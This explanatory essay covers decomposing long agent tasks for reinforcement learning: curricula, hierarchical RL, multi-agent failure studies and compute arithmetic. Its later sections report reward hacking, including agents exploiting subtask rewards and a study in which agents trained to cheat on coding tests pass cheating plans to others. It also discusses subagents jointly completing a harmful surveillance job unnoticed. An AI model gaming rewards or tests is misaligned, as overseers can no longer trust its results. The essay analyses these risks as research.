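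Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model went straight from separate problems to chains of at least three. If it solved only 1% of those chains, 92% of its groups of eight attempts would contain no successes, and it would learn nothing from them. Two-part chains would have been an easier start, but the researchers included them only in the worked solutions, not as a first stage of GRPO. Cheng and colleagues' model already answered about a quarter of the hardest combined questions before GRPO, so it had plenty of successes to learn from.

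The experiments also differ in how much of the combination is new to the model. In Cheng and colleagues' data, even the questions for a single skill required a chain of two to five facts, so the model could already use one answer to find the next and only had to learn to switch between memory and the prompt. OMEGA's test problems were meant to require merging methods rather than using them one after the other. A coding agent that can already run a script and then fix the code that depends on it is closer to Cheng and colleagues' model.

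#### Which examples to imitate first

Cheng and colleagues recommend imitating the separate skills first, while Kong and colleagues found that imitating combinations worked better, even on tests of single functions. The difference may come from how much the imitation and GRPO data overlapped. Cheng and colleagues split one collection of combined questions between the two stages, so during GRPO the model probably practised many patterns it had already memorised. Kong and colleagues found that GRPO helped most on new combinations when its training data shared no combinations with the imitation data, and least when the imitation data already contained all of them.

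Both groups agree that the model needs every basic skill before reinforcement learning starts. When Kong and colleagues left four of the 24 functions out of the imitation data, the model's accuracy on new three-function problems after GRPO was 36% instead of 55%, even though GRPO used all 24.

### Training on two parts to improve three

Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Composition-RL*, automatically combine ordinary mathematics problems. Suppose the answer to one problem is 7, and another problem contains the number 1. They call the first answer X, replace the 1 with Y, and add the sentence "Y is 6 less than X." The model now has to solve the first problem before it can solve the second. The combined problem has the same answer as the second problem, so the existing answer key still works.

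They trained models on either the original problems or two-part problems, with equal numbers of updates, and tested them on three-part problems.

| Model size | Trained on single problems | Trained on two-part problems |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

The models had never practised three-part problems, so what they learned from two-part problems carried over to longer ones. Two-part training also helped with ordinary problems. With 12,000 training problems, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 30.3% on six standard benchmarks after two-part training and 28.1% after single-problem training.

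The benefit depended on the model having to find an intermediate result and rely on it. When Xu and colleagues put two unrelated problems in one prompt, the benchmark average fell to 24.8%. When they linked the problems but gave the model the connecting value, the average was 28.0%. Only 0.43% of the attempts they analysed reached the right final answer with a wrong intermediate value, so the final reward also checked the first part almost perfectly.

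Training on single problems did transfer to two-part problems to some extent. Xu and colleagues tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model before and after another group trained it on ordinary mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose by 2.3 points on single problems and by 6.6 points on two-part ones. Many ordinary mathematics problems already require several linked steps, which may be why training on them transfers better than training on single list operations.

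For the database agent, the equivalent of a two-part problem is to write the migration script and then update five callers that depend on it, with a reward only for passing the callers' tests. The agent would have to work from its own script, including any mistakes, instead of a flawless one. The mathematics results may overstate the benefit, since only a single number passes from one problem to the next, whereas a migration passes on a whole database.

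### Combining skills outside the model

A builder can try to keep a model from meeting unfamiliar states instead of teaching it to cope with them. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, do this with a harness, the program that controls a model's input and carries out its commands. An ordinary agent rereads its whole history at every turn, so a long task eventually produces inputs unlike any in training. In their preferred harness, the Recursive Language Model, the long text stays outside the model's context. The model writes code that cuts the text into pieces, sends each piece to a fresh model call and combines the answers. Each call therefore gets a short, familiar problem, even if the whole task is new.

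Zhang and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on short tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. Without a harness, the model often learned the short tasks better but improved less on the long ones. With the Recursive Language Model as its harness, its score on the long tasks closely followed its score in training.

A simpler harness, which could run code but not call further models, also did well when a program could solve the task. It did worse when the task required judging many short pieces of text, such as categorizing each one. The Recursive Language Model also transferred best between subjects that need the same strategy. For instance, the researchers trained it to find texts with a similar writing style and tested it on finding similar mathematics problems.

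These experiments still trained on whole tasks, though shorter ones. Zhang and colleagues then trained individual model calls separately. They built easy artificial exercises that resemble what the model would see inside the harness, with fake tools and fake replies from other calls. They then ran the trained model, RLM-27B, in the real harness. On eight difficult benchmarks, it scored 26.9% higher on average than its base model, Qwen3.8-27B, did in the same harness, and it used about half as many tokens.

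This is the best evidence that separately trained parts can work together without training on the real whole task. It fits He and colleagues' explanation, because the harness keeps C low by making the states in the whole task resemble those the agent practiced on. But the harness doesn't stop errors from adding up, since a task 64 times as long may need many more calls, and each can go wrong.

The approach also needs a task that splits into fairly independent pieces. Updating 40 callers mostly fits, since a fresh model call can update each one using a page of notes. Choosing the time format can't be split up this way, because a single person or model call has to see the old data, the new database and the callers to make the right choice.

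### Merging specialists

Some AI companies train separate copies of a model for whole fields, such as mathematics, coding and web search, and then merge these specialists by distillation, in which one student model learns to imitate them. The student can write its own attempts at a task, and training then reduces the difference between the probabilities that the student and the specialist for that field give to each token. Each specialist can have its own reward and training schedule, and users get a single model.

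Distillation can pass on every specialist's skills without teaching the student to combine them. A student that imitates a database specialist on database tasks and a coding specialist on coding tasks may never practise a job that needs both. When the student has to choose a time format during the database move, it isn't obvious which specialist it should imitate, since neither was trained on how its choices affect the other's work.

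Xu and colleagues' experiments with physics and mathematics give a rough idea of what could be missing, although they didn't merge any specialists. They trained the 4-billion-parameter model in four ways and averaged each version's scores over the six benchmarks.

| Training problems | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mathematics only | 28.1% |
| Mathematics and physics, mixed together | 26.8% |
| Mathematics first, then physics | 29.5% |
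| Physics problems linked to mathematics problems | 32.6% |

Some of the advantage of linked problems may come from their number, since there were 141,000 of them and only 12,000 original mathematics problems. But linking also beat mixing, 25.7% to 23.0%, in a smaller experiment that started from 10,000 problems in several sciences. A builder who merges specialists should therefore train the merged model on some tasks that cross their fields.

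### How much whole-task training is needed

A model that has learned each skill well may need little training on tasks that combine them. Once Cheng and colleagues' model had learned two skills separately, training on as few as 50 questions that combined them improved it noticeably. With 12,800 such questions, or 7% of the full set, it matched a model trained by imitation on all 181,000. However, these questions involved at most five facts, and a job with hundreds of turns may need more combined training.

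The whole-task training also has to include every skill. Kong and colleagues removed eight of the 24 functions from GRPO training, then put them back in different ways. Practising the missing functions alone didn't help much with longer problems, but practising them in combination with others restored most of the lost accuracy. If the database agent learns a new skill such as converting time zones late in training, it should practise that skill as part of a migration as well as in isolated exercises.

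Sequence length also matters. In experiments by He and colleagues, models trained on sequences of 5 to 10 operations still became less accurate on longer ones, most sharply in the branching task. Training the database agent on two linked stages is a good start, but some of its training should cover the full job.

The builder should also keep the whole-task reward while training on parts. BEACON, the milestone method described earlier, did far worse on household tasks when it learned only from the segments between milestones.

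The builder can check how well the stages combine by comparing the agent's success rate on whole jobs with the product of its success rates on the separate stages. If the database agent passes its four stages 95%, 90%, 90% and 80% of the time, it should complete about 62% of whole jobs. If it completes about 60%, the stages combine well, and more practice on the weakest stage is the best use of compute. If it completes only 30%, the stages probably start from states that practice didn't cover, or their checks miss something that matters later. The builder should then train more on linked stages and whole jobs. If it completes none in several hundred attempts, GRPO can't learn from whole jobs yet, and the builder should start with two linked stages.

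## Failures that appear only in the whole task

Every stage of the database move can pass its check while the finished service shows customers the wrong times. Suppose a customer has booked an appointment for 10:00 in a city two hours ahead of universal time (UTC). The migration script converts this to 08:00 UTC, and its check confirms the conversion. The updated callers, however, treat every stored time as local. Their check passes because it creates a new appointment for 10:00, which they store and read back as 10:00. But they show the customer's migrated appointment at 08:00. Neither check catches this error because neither uses a caller to display an appointment that the script has moved.

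Either convention would work if both stages used it. More training on each stage's own check wouldn't remove the error, because the agent already passes both checks.

### Five causes

A mismatch between parts is one of five ways in which a whole task can fail although its subtasks succeed.

| Cause | How it could happen in the database move |
|---|---|
| Parts fit badly together | The script stores UTC, and the callers read local time |
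| No subtask owns a requirement | The old database hid payment details from most staff, and no stage copies those permissions |
| A local shortcut harms a later stage | The script switches off the rule that every order needs a customer, so the copy finishes without errors, but the callers later save orders that belong to nobody |
| Small harms add up | Each of the 40 callers keeps 3 connections open, and the database allows only 100 |
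| The split was wrong from the start | The service has to stay online, so customers keep changing the old database after the script has copied it |

#### Parts that fit badly together

*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) describes a shop that keeps its prices in a database. One agent adds a cache, a temporary copy of the prices that is faster to read, and makes the existing update function clear it. Meanwhile, another agent adds a function that updates many prices at once but doesn't clear the cache. Each change works alone, and the two merge without a conflict. But when the new function lowers a price from 100 to 80, the shop still shows the cached price of 100.

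To measure such failures, researchers changed functions in Django, a widely used web framework, while an agent wrote code that relied on the old versions. The combined code failed in 105 of 108 runs. Of 834 runs based on pairs of real changes to Django, only one failed this way. Developers had already reviewed those real changes and may have made them compatible, so neither figure measures how often the problem occurs in everyday work.

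A mismatch can also begin with the orchestrator's instructions to a subagent. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) describes an orchestrator that was asked for the release year of *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel. The orchestrator didn't know the book and told its subagent to look up a song with the same title. The subagent correctly reported that the song came out in 2015, which was the wrong answer to the user's question. The subagent would have received full marks under a reward for answering the delegated question.

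#### Requirements that no subtask owns

In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents different features to add to the same software and let them message each other. In one case, the agents agreed on which lines each would edit but never discussed the values their code should use. Their edits didn't overlap, but the combined program failed. Overall, messaging reduced editing conflicts but didn't significantly raise the success rate.

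Sometimes an orchestrator never assigns the work. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, lists this as a common failure, along with instructions that leave out necessary information and subtasks that start before their inputs exist.

#### Shortcuts and small harms

The robot in the two-door example took a local shortcut when it left by the nearer door. *MASPO* (2026), a method for improving agents' prompts, searches for such cases, where an agent meets its own objective but the system fails. It scores a prompt by the agent's output, how well the next agents do with that output, and the final result.

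Small harms are harder to find because none looks serious on its own. Together, the 40 callers would need 120 connections, but a test of one caller uses only three. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026), later edits broke 197 tests, and 108 of them never passed again. Checks on each new edit would miss this damage unless they also included the old tests.

#### A bad split

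If one agent can do a job better than two, dividing the job may be the problem. CooperBench deliberately gives paired agents features to add that affect the same code. Agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on only 25% of its 652 tasks when they worked in pairs, about half the rate of one agent that added both features. In an experiment with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may coordinate better. A sensible orchestrator would also try to avoid giving agents features that overlap in this way.

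A single agent can also overlook part of a job. In one project from *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, an agent working alone wrote code to merge conflicting edits and tested it mostly on example files with one ordinary conflict. Its final version passed 5 of 20 tests, while a system with subagents passed 18.

### How large the gap is

A longer task has more chances to fail, so a lower success rate doesn't by itself mean that its parts interact badly. The previous section accounts for this by comparing the whole task's success rate with the product of the stages' success rates. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) recommends calculating that product before running the whole task. The stage rates must come from compatible starting states, or the product will describe a task that no agent could carry out.

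#### HiRoC

*Beyond Flat Policies* (Kong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents HiRoC, a method for training robots. A planner looks at the scene and names the next subgoal, such as "lift the soup", and an executor moves the robot. Kong, Chen and colleagues tested the planner on recorded episodes of different lengths. As episodes got longer, its score for single subgoals stayed near 95%, while its score for whole episodes fell from 91.6% to 80.4%. These results seem at first to show a large gap between performance on single subgoals and on whole tasks.

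If errors are independent and each subgoal is right with probability p, an episode of n subgoals is entirely right with probability pⁿ. The last column shows the n that would explain each result.

| Episodes | Single subgoals | Whole episodes | Subgoals needed to explain the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 94.9% | 91.6% | 1.7 |
| Medium | 95.2% | 84.0% | 3.5 |
| Long | 95.1% | 80.4% | 4.3 |

The paper doesn't give the average number of subgoals, but its example of putting soup in a basket has four. If each subgoal succeeds 95.1% of the time and errors are independent, an episode with four subgoals should succeed 82% of the time. Another example, with two pots to move, has at least six subgoals, so it should succeed 74% of the time or less. The long episodes therefore did about as well as expected with independent errors, or slightly better, and these scores show no sign of an extra failure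 in the whole task.

The scores also measure the planner's predictions, not what the robot achieved. When the planner and executor ran together in simulation, they completed 98.0% of tasks in the set of tasks designed to be long, compared with 84.4% to 96.0% in the three other sets.

#### Larger gaps

*Let the Mind Conceive, Let the Hand Achieve* (2026) reports on a robot policy that succeeded 98% of the time at swapping blocks when tested on that skill alone. At that rate, in a job with ten such subtasks, it would complete about nine on average before its first failure. In the composed task, it completed about one, and its success rate was about 53%, a drop that independent errors can't explain. Adding an orchestrator raised the success rate to 86% and the average to more than six subtasks. The success rate on the isolated skill stayed at 98%, so the improvement came from how the system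 joined the subtasks.

Agents may also finish a smaller share of their subtasks as the job grows. In *SkillHorizon* (2026), which builds long tasks from many skills, five models completed an average of 90.4% of the local goals at the smallest workload and 46.8% at the largest. Many stopped before finishing, with plenty of tool calls left. Using the 90% rate from the smallest workload to predict success on the largest jobs would therefore give a large overestimate, even if the subtasks were independent.

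Partial scores can hide how few tasks an agent finishes. On the complex tasks in *RoboLab* (2026), a robot policy earned 44% of the available credit but completed only 13.5% of the tasks, because its failed attempts earned 35% of the credit on average. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) also gives partial credit on long command-line jobs. Among the 17 models tested, the best passed 28.3% of the tasks and the average was 6.4%. Agents often ran out of time after making partial progress or stopped early after wrongly judging the task complete.

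### What studies of failed runs found

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) contains the best-known classification of these failures. Six experts helped define 14 types from records of real runs, and a language model then labelled 1,642 runs of seven systems. Agreement between annotators was 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Faults in the system's design, such as unclear roles, made up the largest group.

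Later studies use different samples and categories. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines debates in which several agents answer the same question and discuss their answers. *Failure as a Process* (2026) looks for the decisive error in each failed run by coding agents that use a command line. Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs from CooperBench.

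| Study | Sample | How it classified failures | Rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues | 1,642 runs of seven multi-agent systems | Expert categories, labels by a language model | Design 44.2%, misalignment between agents 32.4%, verification 23.5% |
| Khatua and colleagues | 50 failed runs by pairs of coding agents | By hand | Wrong expectations of the partner 42%, broken commitments 32%, poor communication 26% |
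| Pitre and colleagues | 3,211 failed debates | Labels by language models, checked against people on 200 debates | Failure to recover in 94.9%, faulty agreement in 83.4% |
| *Failure as a Process* | 1,184 failed command-line runs | One root cause for each decisive error | Misused information 57.9%, lack of competence 32.8%, environment 9.3% |

The percentages aren't comparable across rows. A debate can have several faults, for example, while the command-line study counts one cause per run. Classification is also difficult. When three annotators in *Repair or Resample?* (2026) labelled 536 multi-agent runs with categories based on Cemri and colleagues' work, their agreement on the main category was only 0.62.

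Pitre and colleagues also labelled 500 debates that ended with the right answer and found at least one error in 91.2% of them. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35%, but recovery from errors went wrong in 37% of the successful debates and 94% of the failed ones. This suggests that a system can tolerate many small mistakes if a later step catches them. Using seven agents instead of three didn't significantly reduce failures, but letting the agents search for evidence cut the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6% to 36.4%.

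#### Training, prompts or tools

These studies mainly show how prompted agents fail. The agents weren't trained on separate subtasks, so we can't use the results to estimate how often subtask rewards cause the failures.

Some failures have nothing to do with what the agents learned. *Agent Mesh* (2026) describes software around the agents that stopped correct work, including an emergency cut-off that triggered when it shouldn't have. In *MASLab* (2025), answers in the wrong format caused 22% to 57% of one multi-agent system's errors, depending on the benchmark. A stricter parser or a clearer template might fix many of these formatting errors without training.

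Prompts and workflow matter too. Cemri and colleagues raised one system's success by 9.4 percentage points with better prompts and by 15.6 points with a different workflow. Better prompts helped much less in CooperBench, where agents often ignored plans that their partners had clearly explained.

To check whether training caused a failure, the builder can run the same jobs with the agent as it was before subtask training, keeping the prompts and tools unchanged. If the old agent handles time zones correctly and the new one doesn't, training is the likely cause. For example, the score of Karabiyik's pipeline, described earlier, fell after training improved one agent's local reward.

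### Whether agents exploit their subtask rewards

An agent exploits a subtask reward when it earns the reward in a way that doesn't help the whole task. There is little direct evidence of this in language-model agents trained on parts of long, realistic tasks. Most of the evidence comes from small environments or from related kinds of training.

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) has one of the clearest examples, though it uses a simple grid world. The agent had to pick up a key and open a door, and its reward depended on keeping several "needs" low, including one for grasping objects. When these needs grew quickly, 18 of 20 trained agents repeatedly picked up an object to satisfy the grasping need, while their needs to explore and open the door stayed high. When the needs grew slowly, none did this.

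*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, warns of the same behaviour in web agents. An agent that earns points for filling in a field can learn to keep filling in fields without ever submitting the form. Zhang lists five kinds of reward hacking in multi-agent systems, including spurious parallelism, needless tool calls and long messages written to impress a judge. Zhang says researchers had directly measured at least two of the five.

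HiRoC's ablation shows how badly subtask rewards can work alone. Its executor normally learns from both the result of the whole task and a score for its subtasks. On one set of ten robot tasks, it succeeded 96% of the time with both, 95.2% without the subtask score, and 4% without the whole-task result. BEACON's success on household tasks also collapsed when it trained only on segments between milestones. But a low success rate doesn't show whether the robot exploited its subtask score or failed to learn. Kong, Chen and colleagues don't describe what the robot did when it failed.

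There is better evidence that an exploit can spread once one agent has learned it. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), researchers deliberately produced coding agents that had learned to cheat on automated tests during reinforcement learning, then paired them with agents that hadn't. The cheating agents wrote plans for cheating, and the other agents carried them out. Orchestrators sometimes gave more work to the cheating agents, and a final step that chose among several solutions could keep solutions that relied on cheating. An exploit learned on one subtask might therefore survive the later stages, though these agents had trained on coding problems, not on parts of a longer task.

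A more direct experiment would be to train two copies of the same subagent, one on its local check and one on the result of the whole task, and then count the jobs in which the local check passes but the whole task fails. Farquhar and colleagues' MONA experiments come close, but those with language models have only two steps.

### Who notices a harmful whole

Dividing a task also raises a safety concern, because an agent trained on a subtask reward has no incentive to notice that the whole task is harmful and may not have enough information to do so. Suppose a company uses the database move to find out which of its employees visit a psychiatrist. One subagent copies the clinic's appointments, another matches names across two tables, and a third formats a report. Each does routine data work and passes its check. The orchestrator has the full request, but its reward depends on whether the report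 is correct.

Hiding information can make this worse. In Dayan and Hinton's feudal design, a worker never learns the purpose of its orders. A single model that read the whole request might refuse it, but three subagents given only short instructions might see no reason to.

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues more broadly that accidents can result from interactions between components even when each one works as designed, so checking each component can't replace checking the whole system.

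The main reply is that small steps are easier to oversee. An engineer can review a one-page migration script more reliably than a record of 300 commands. MONA depends on this advantage, since its overseer has to judge only one step at a time. The builder can also limit what each subagent can do, for instance by letting the one that updates callers edit code but not delete tables.

*GeoDisaster* (2026), which trains agents to analyse disasters from maps and images, argues that with only a final reward, an agent that breaks the rules of its role is still rewarded if other agents make up for the damage. The method therefore checks each agent's steps against a written contract and rewards the agent for following it. For the database agent, such a contract could forbid switching off the new database's safety rules, even if the test suite would pass without them.

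The reply is convincing for harm visible within a step, such as a deleted table or a deliberately easy test. It doesn't cover the report on psychiatric visits, because every step there looks acceptable. A builder who divides the work therefore also needs a reviewer, either a person or a separate model, who sees both the original request and the final result and doesn't earn a reward for finishing the job. It's unknown how much protection this adds, but one could test it by giving reviewers the same harmful jobs in divided and undivided form and counting how many they stop.

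### How to test for these failures

#### Hold out whole tasks

The builder should reserve some complete jobs for testing and not use them in training or in choosing the subtasks. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) suggests constructing such jobs by starting with a short task and adding subtasks that even a perfect agent couldn't skip, so the builder can see where performance drops. For the database agent, the first version might have one table and two callers. The second could add a table of appointments, and the third could add a nightly report that uses that table.

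The tests should follow data across stages. To reveal the time error, a test has to create an appointment in the old database, run the script and read the result through an updated caller. Just creating an appointment and reading it back doesn't reveal the error.

#### Swap in a perfect component

Language models are unreliable at finding the cause when a whole task fails. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study in which the best automated method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the decisive step only 14.2% of the time. A more dependable test is to replace one component with a perfect version and run the task again. *Let the Mind Conceive, Let the Hand Achieve* replaces its subtask-completion detector with a signal taken directly from the environment's true state.

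Suppose an engineer prepares correct versions of the first three stages for 50 database moves, with these results:

| Stages replaced | Jobs that pass |
|---|---|
| None | 15 |
| Schema map | 16 |
| Migration script | 30 |
| Callers | 19 |
| All three | 48 |

The script is the best place to start because replacing it alone fixes 15 jobs. Replacing one stage at a time fixes at most 20 jobs in total, while replacing all three together fixes 33. So at least 13 jobs have faults in more than one stage, or have parts that work only with each other. If many jobs still failed with all three stages replaced, the builder should suspect a missing requirement or a bad split, which more training on the stages wouldn't fix.

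The engineer has to choose conventions before making the replacements, because either a script that keeps local times or callers that read UTC would fix the appointment error. If the engineer's replacement script also stores UTC, the error remains and the callers appear to be at fault.

#### Check the boundaries

To find parts that fail only in combination, the builder should run the same tests on each part alone and on the combined work. Xia, Wu and Park at first ran only a change's own tests on it before merging, then ran both changes' tests on the merged code. Some changes broke the other task's tests on their own, so merging seemed to cause failures that were already there. After Xia, Wu and Park ran both sets of tests before merging as well, and stopped agents from editing the tests, nearly all the apparent failures in the real Django changes disappeared.

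The next step is to pass on the information each part needs. When Xia, Wu and Park gave the agent a short message describing the other change, 82% of runs on their artificial Django tasks succeeded. The message was complete and accurate, but an agent's own note might not be. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) recommends preventing conflicts earlier by giving parallel agents separate areas of the code and merging changes to a shared interface before the code that uses it.

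Subagents also need to report what went wrong. In Stojanovska and colleagues' tests, when a website refused access, a single agent still answered about 73% of the affected items correctly. With compulsory delegation the figure was 54%, perhaps because the orchestrator saw only the subagent's final answer, not the failed visit. Telling subagents to report such failures brought limited gains, so the builder may need to require an error field in every report.

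A check at a subtask boundary is more useful if it can send work back. *ArcticSwarm* (Yoon, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that when GPT-5 answered a BrowseComp question incorrectly, the right answer had already appeared somewhere in the run 58% of the time. In the paper's system, reviewers compare each candidate answer with the evidence and can reopen the search if a check fails. The system scored 82.6% on 830 BrowseComp-like questions with a smaller open model, and removing these checks lowered the score by 5.9 points.

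#### Finish with whole-task training

After repairing the boundaries, the builder should train the agent on complete jobs with the outcome reward. The agent then practises from the states its own earlier stages produce, which reduces the coverage shift described in the previous section. *What Broke & Why* recommends giving any remaining subtask rewards only when the agent reaches the real goal. This removes the incentive to collect subtask rewards without finishing the job, but it also removes the training signal when every attempt fails. A builder can give subtask rewards unconditionally while successes are rare, then add the condition once the agent completes some jobs.

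The final test needs a fresh set of held-out jobs, because the first set has already guided the repairs. The builder should first read any failures where the agent passed the stage checks but failed the test suite, because the subtask rewards would have counted those jobs as successes.

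## Whether decomposition lowers the training compute

Suppose a job has ten independent stages, and an untrained agent completes each one 30% of the time. The agent completes the whole job with probability 0.3¹⁰, or about once in 169,000 attempts. If it practises each stage separately, it needs about 3.3 attempts per success, so about 33 stage runs give it one success at every stage.

The saving shrinks quickly as the agent improves. The table counts the work in stage runs and assumes that all stages take equally long.

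| Success per stage | Whole attempts per success | Stage runs for one whole success | Stage runs for one success at each stage | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 169,000 | 1,690,000 | 33 | 51,000 |
| 50% | 1,024 | 10,240 | 20 | 512 |
| 70% | 35 | 354 | 14 | 25 |
| 90% | 2.9 | 29 | 11 | 2.6 |
| 95% | 1.7 | 17 | 11 | 1.6 |

When the agent's success rate reaches 95% on each stage, it completes 60% of whole jobs, and most of the compute saving is gone. Training on stages separately also becomes less informative. In GRPO groups of eight, 66% of the groups for a single stage would contain only successes and provide no training signal, while 98% of the groups for the whole job would contain both successes and failures.

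This arithmetic assumes that every stage has its own check and that correct starting states are available for the later stages. The untrained agent almost never reaches those states, so an engineer or a stronger model has to produce them. The arithmetic also assumes that success at one stage is independent of success at the others. If half the jobs are easy, with 55% success per stage, and half are hard, with 5%, the average per stage is still 30%, but the agent completes about one whole job in 790, which makes whole-task training far less hopeless.

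The comparison is also with the most wasteful alternative, an agent that always attempts the full job and learns only from the final result.

### When repeated subtasks save experience

*On Efficiency in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Wen, Precup and colleagues, 2020) works out when a known division into subtasks helps an agent learn. Its example is a robot that collects rubbish in a building where many floors have the same layout. What the robot learns on one floor applies to every other floor with that layout.

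They measure learning by regret, the total reward an agent loses over its attempts compared with the best policy. Leaving out logarithms, they compare these upper bounds on regret after T attempts:

- **Without the division:** H^(3/2) · |S| · √(|A|T)
- **With the division:** H^(3/2) · M · √(K|A|T)

H is the length of an attempt, |S| is the number of states, and |A| is the number of actions. M is the number of states in the largest subtask, including its exits, and K is the number of types of subtask.

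Suppose the building has 2,000 states on 50 floors of two types, with about 40 states per floor. The division replaces |S| = 2,000 with M√K ≈ 40√2 ≈ 57, so the bound falls by a factor of about 35. Average regret per attempt falls in proportion to 1/√T, so if both bounds are tight, the robot needs about 1/1,250 as many attempts to reach the same average.

Both bounds contain the same factor for the length of an attempt, H^(3/2). Dividing the task therefore changes how training compute grows with length only if longer tasks contain more copies of the same subtasks. For example, a taller building with the same two types of floor has more states, but M and K stay the same. In the database move, the 40 callers may fall into a few types, so this repetition could plausibly reduce the compute needed to learn them. The schema map and the migration script each occur once per job, so the agent can save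 compute on them only by reusing what it learned in other jobs.

Wen and colleagues assume that the agent is given in advance how the task is divided and which subtasks are equivalent. Exits also add computation to planning, as in the two-door example, because the planner computes a separate option for each set of exit values it considers.

A poor division also limits how well an agent can perform, however long it trains. *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026) restates a result by Fruit and Lazaric that splits an agent's regret into two parts. The first comes from learning which options to choose, and is usually smaller than the regret of learning without options because there are fewer decisions. The second is the number of steps multiplied by the gap between the best policy overall and the best policy the options allow. The second part grows for as long as the agent keeps using the options,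 so a flat agent, which has no hierarchy, can eventually overtake it.

Decomposition can help a great deal in specially constructed tasks. *Provable Hierarchy-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a family of tasks in which regret without the hierarchy grows exponentially with the length of a subtask, while a learner that already has the right hierarchy avoids this exponential growth. It also gives examples where tasks appear to fit the hierarchy but using it still loses reward in proportion to the horizon.

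### Exploration as the main benefit

A hierarchical agent may learn faster simply because it finds useful experience sooner. *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019) tested this on a simulated four-legged robot that had to get through a maze or push blocks. Hierarchical agents learned these tasks within 10 million steps, while non-hierarchical agents made almost no progress. The best hierarchical method, HIRO, trains one policy to set a target position every ten steps and a second policy to move towards it.

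The researchers then trained a flat "shadow" agent on a mixture of its own experience (70%) and HIRO's (30%). It performed about as well as HIRO on three of the four tasks and slightly worse on the maze. It did best when each update counted the rewards from three steps instead of one. The flat agent could therefore learn the tasks once another agent had collected useful experience.

They also tried two ways to improve exploration in flat agents, which have no high-level policy choosing subgoals. One method switched between a policy trained on the task and another trained to reach random positions. The other switched at random among five policies, all trained on the task. Each method matched HIRO on three of the four tasks. Keeping the same policy for several steps usually worked better than switching at every step.

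Nachum and colleagues tested a narrow set of robot tasks and did not measure whether skills transfer to new ones. *On Credit Assignment in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2022) later removed the benefits of exploration, generalisation and transfer, and still found an advantage from how a hierarchy assigns rewards. The two studies' results may differ partly because they used different flat baselines, since multi-step rewards already gave the shadow agent some of the same advantage.

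GRPO scores every turn by the final result, so a language-model agent trained with it already has a crude version of multi-step rewards. Following one written subgoal for several turns might still help the agent explore. A builder could test this by training a flat agent on a hierarchical agent's successful attempts. If the flat agent catches up, the builder may need the hierarchy only to collect training data.

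### Lengthening the task in stages

A curriculum is another way to avoid starting with the full task. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) link grade-school mathematics problems so that the answer to each becomes a number in the next. For example, the amount a babysitter earns in one problem helps determine the price of a wallet in the next. The model trains first on single problems, then on chains of two, and so on up to five, and is rewarded only for the final answer.

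They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for 200 updates at each length and compared it with models that received equal training compute.

| Training | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| Single problems only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Chains of five only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| All lengths mixed | 82.8% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
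| One to five, in order | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 18.8% | 9.8% |

The curriculum did much better on chains than any of the alternatives. It also raised accuracy on ordinary competition problems, from 5.1% to 10.5% on the 2024 AIME. However, the mixed baseline is suspicious. A mixture with many easy problems should have provided some useful signal, but the model trained on it became much worse at chains than it was before training.

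The first row is another case where skill on the parts transferred poorly to the whole. The untrained model solved 35% of two-problem chains and 20% of three-problem chains. If its errors on each problem were independent, it would be expected to solve 69% and 57%.

#### The saving in samples

Motwani and colleagues analyse a simplified model in which a chain succeeds only if every step does. When training directly on chains of length H, the number of attempts needed per update grows exponentially with H. A curriculum reduces this to growth in proportion to H, and the total number of attempts over all lengths is polynomial in H.

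Applied to the ten-stage job, the idea works like this:

1. The agent practises only the first stage until it succeeds 95% of the time.
2. It then attempts the first two stages together. If it is still at 30% on the second, it succeeds in 0.95 × 0.3 = 28.5% of attempts.
3. It continues in the same way until it attempts all ten stages. If it succeeds 95% of the time at each of the first nine, it completes the job in 0.95⁹ × 0.3 ≈ 19% of attempts.

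With the curriculum, the agent never has to wait for a one-in-169,000 success. Getting one success at each length takes about 250 stage runs, compared with 33 for separate practice and 1.69 million for training on the whole task from the start. None of these figures includes the further practice needed to reach 95%. Separate practice still takes fewer runs, but the curriculum avoids nearly all of the extra runs that whole-task training needs, and the agent always starts from states that its own earlier work produced.

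The proof assumes that each added step uses its own parameters, whereas a real language model shares its parameters across all steps. It also assumes that the model doesn't forget earlier steps and that later steps don't become too hard to improve. In the same simplified setting, rewarding every correct step also reduces the growth from exponential to polynomial, so a builder can get this reduction without training the parts separately.

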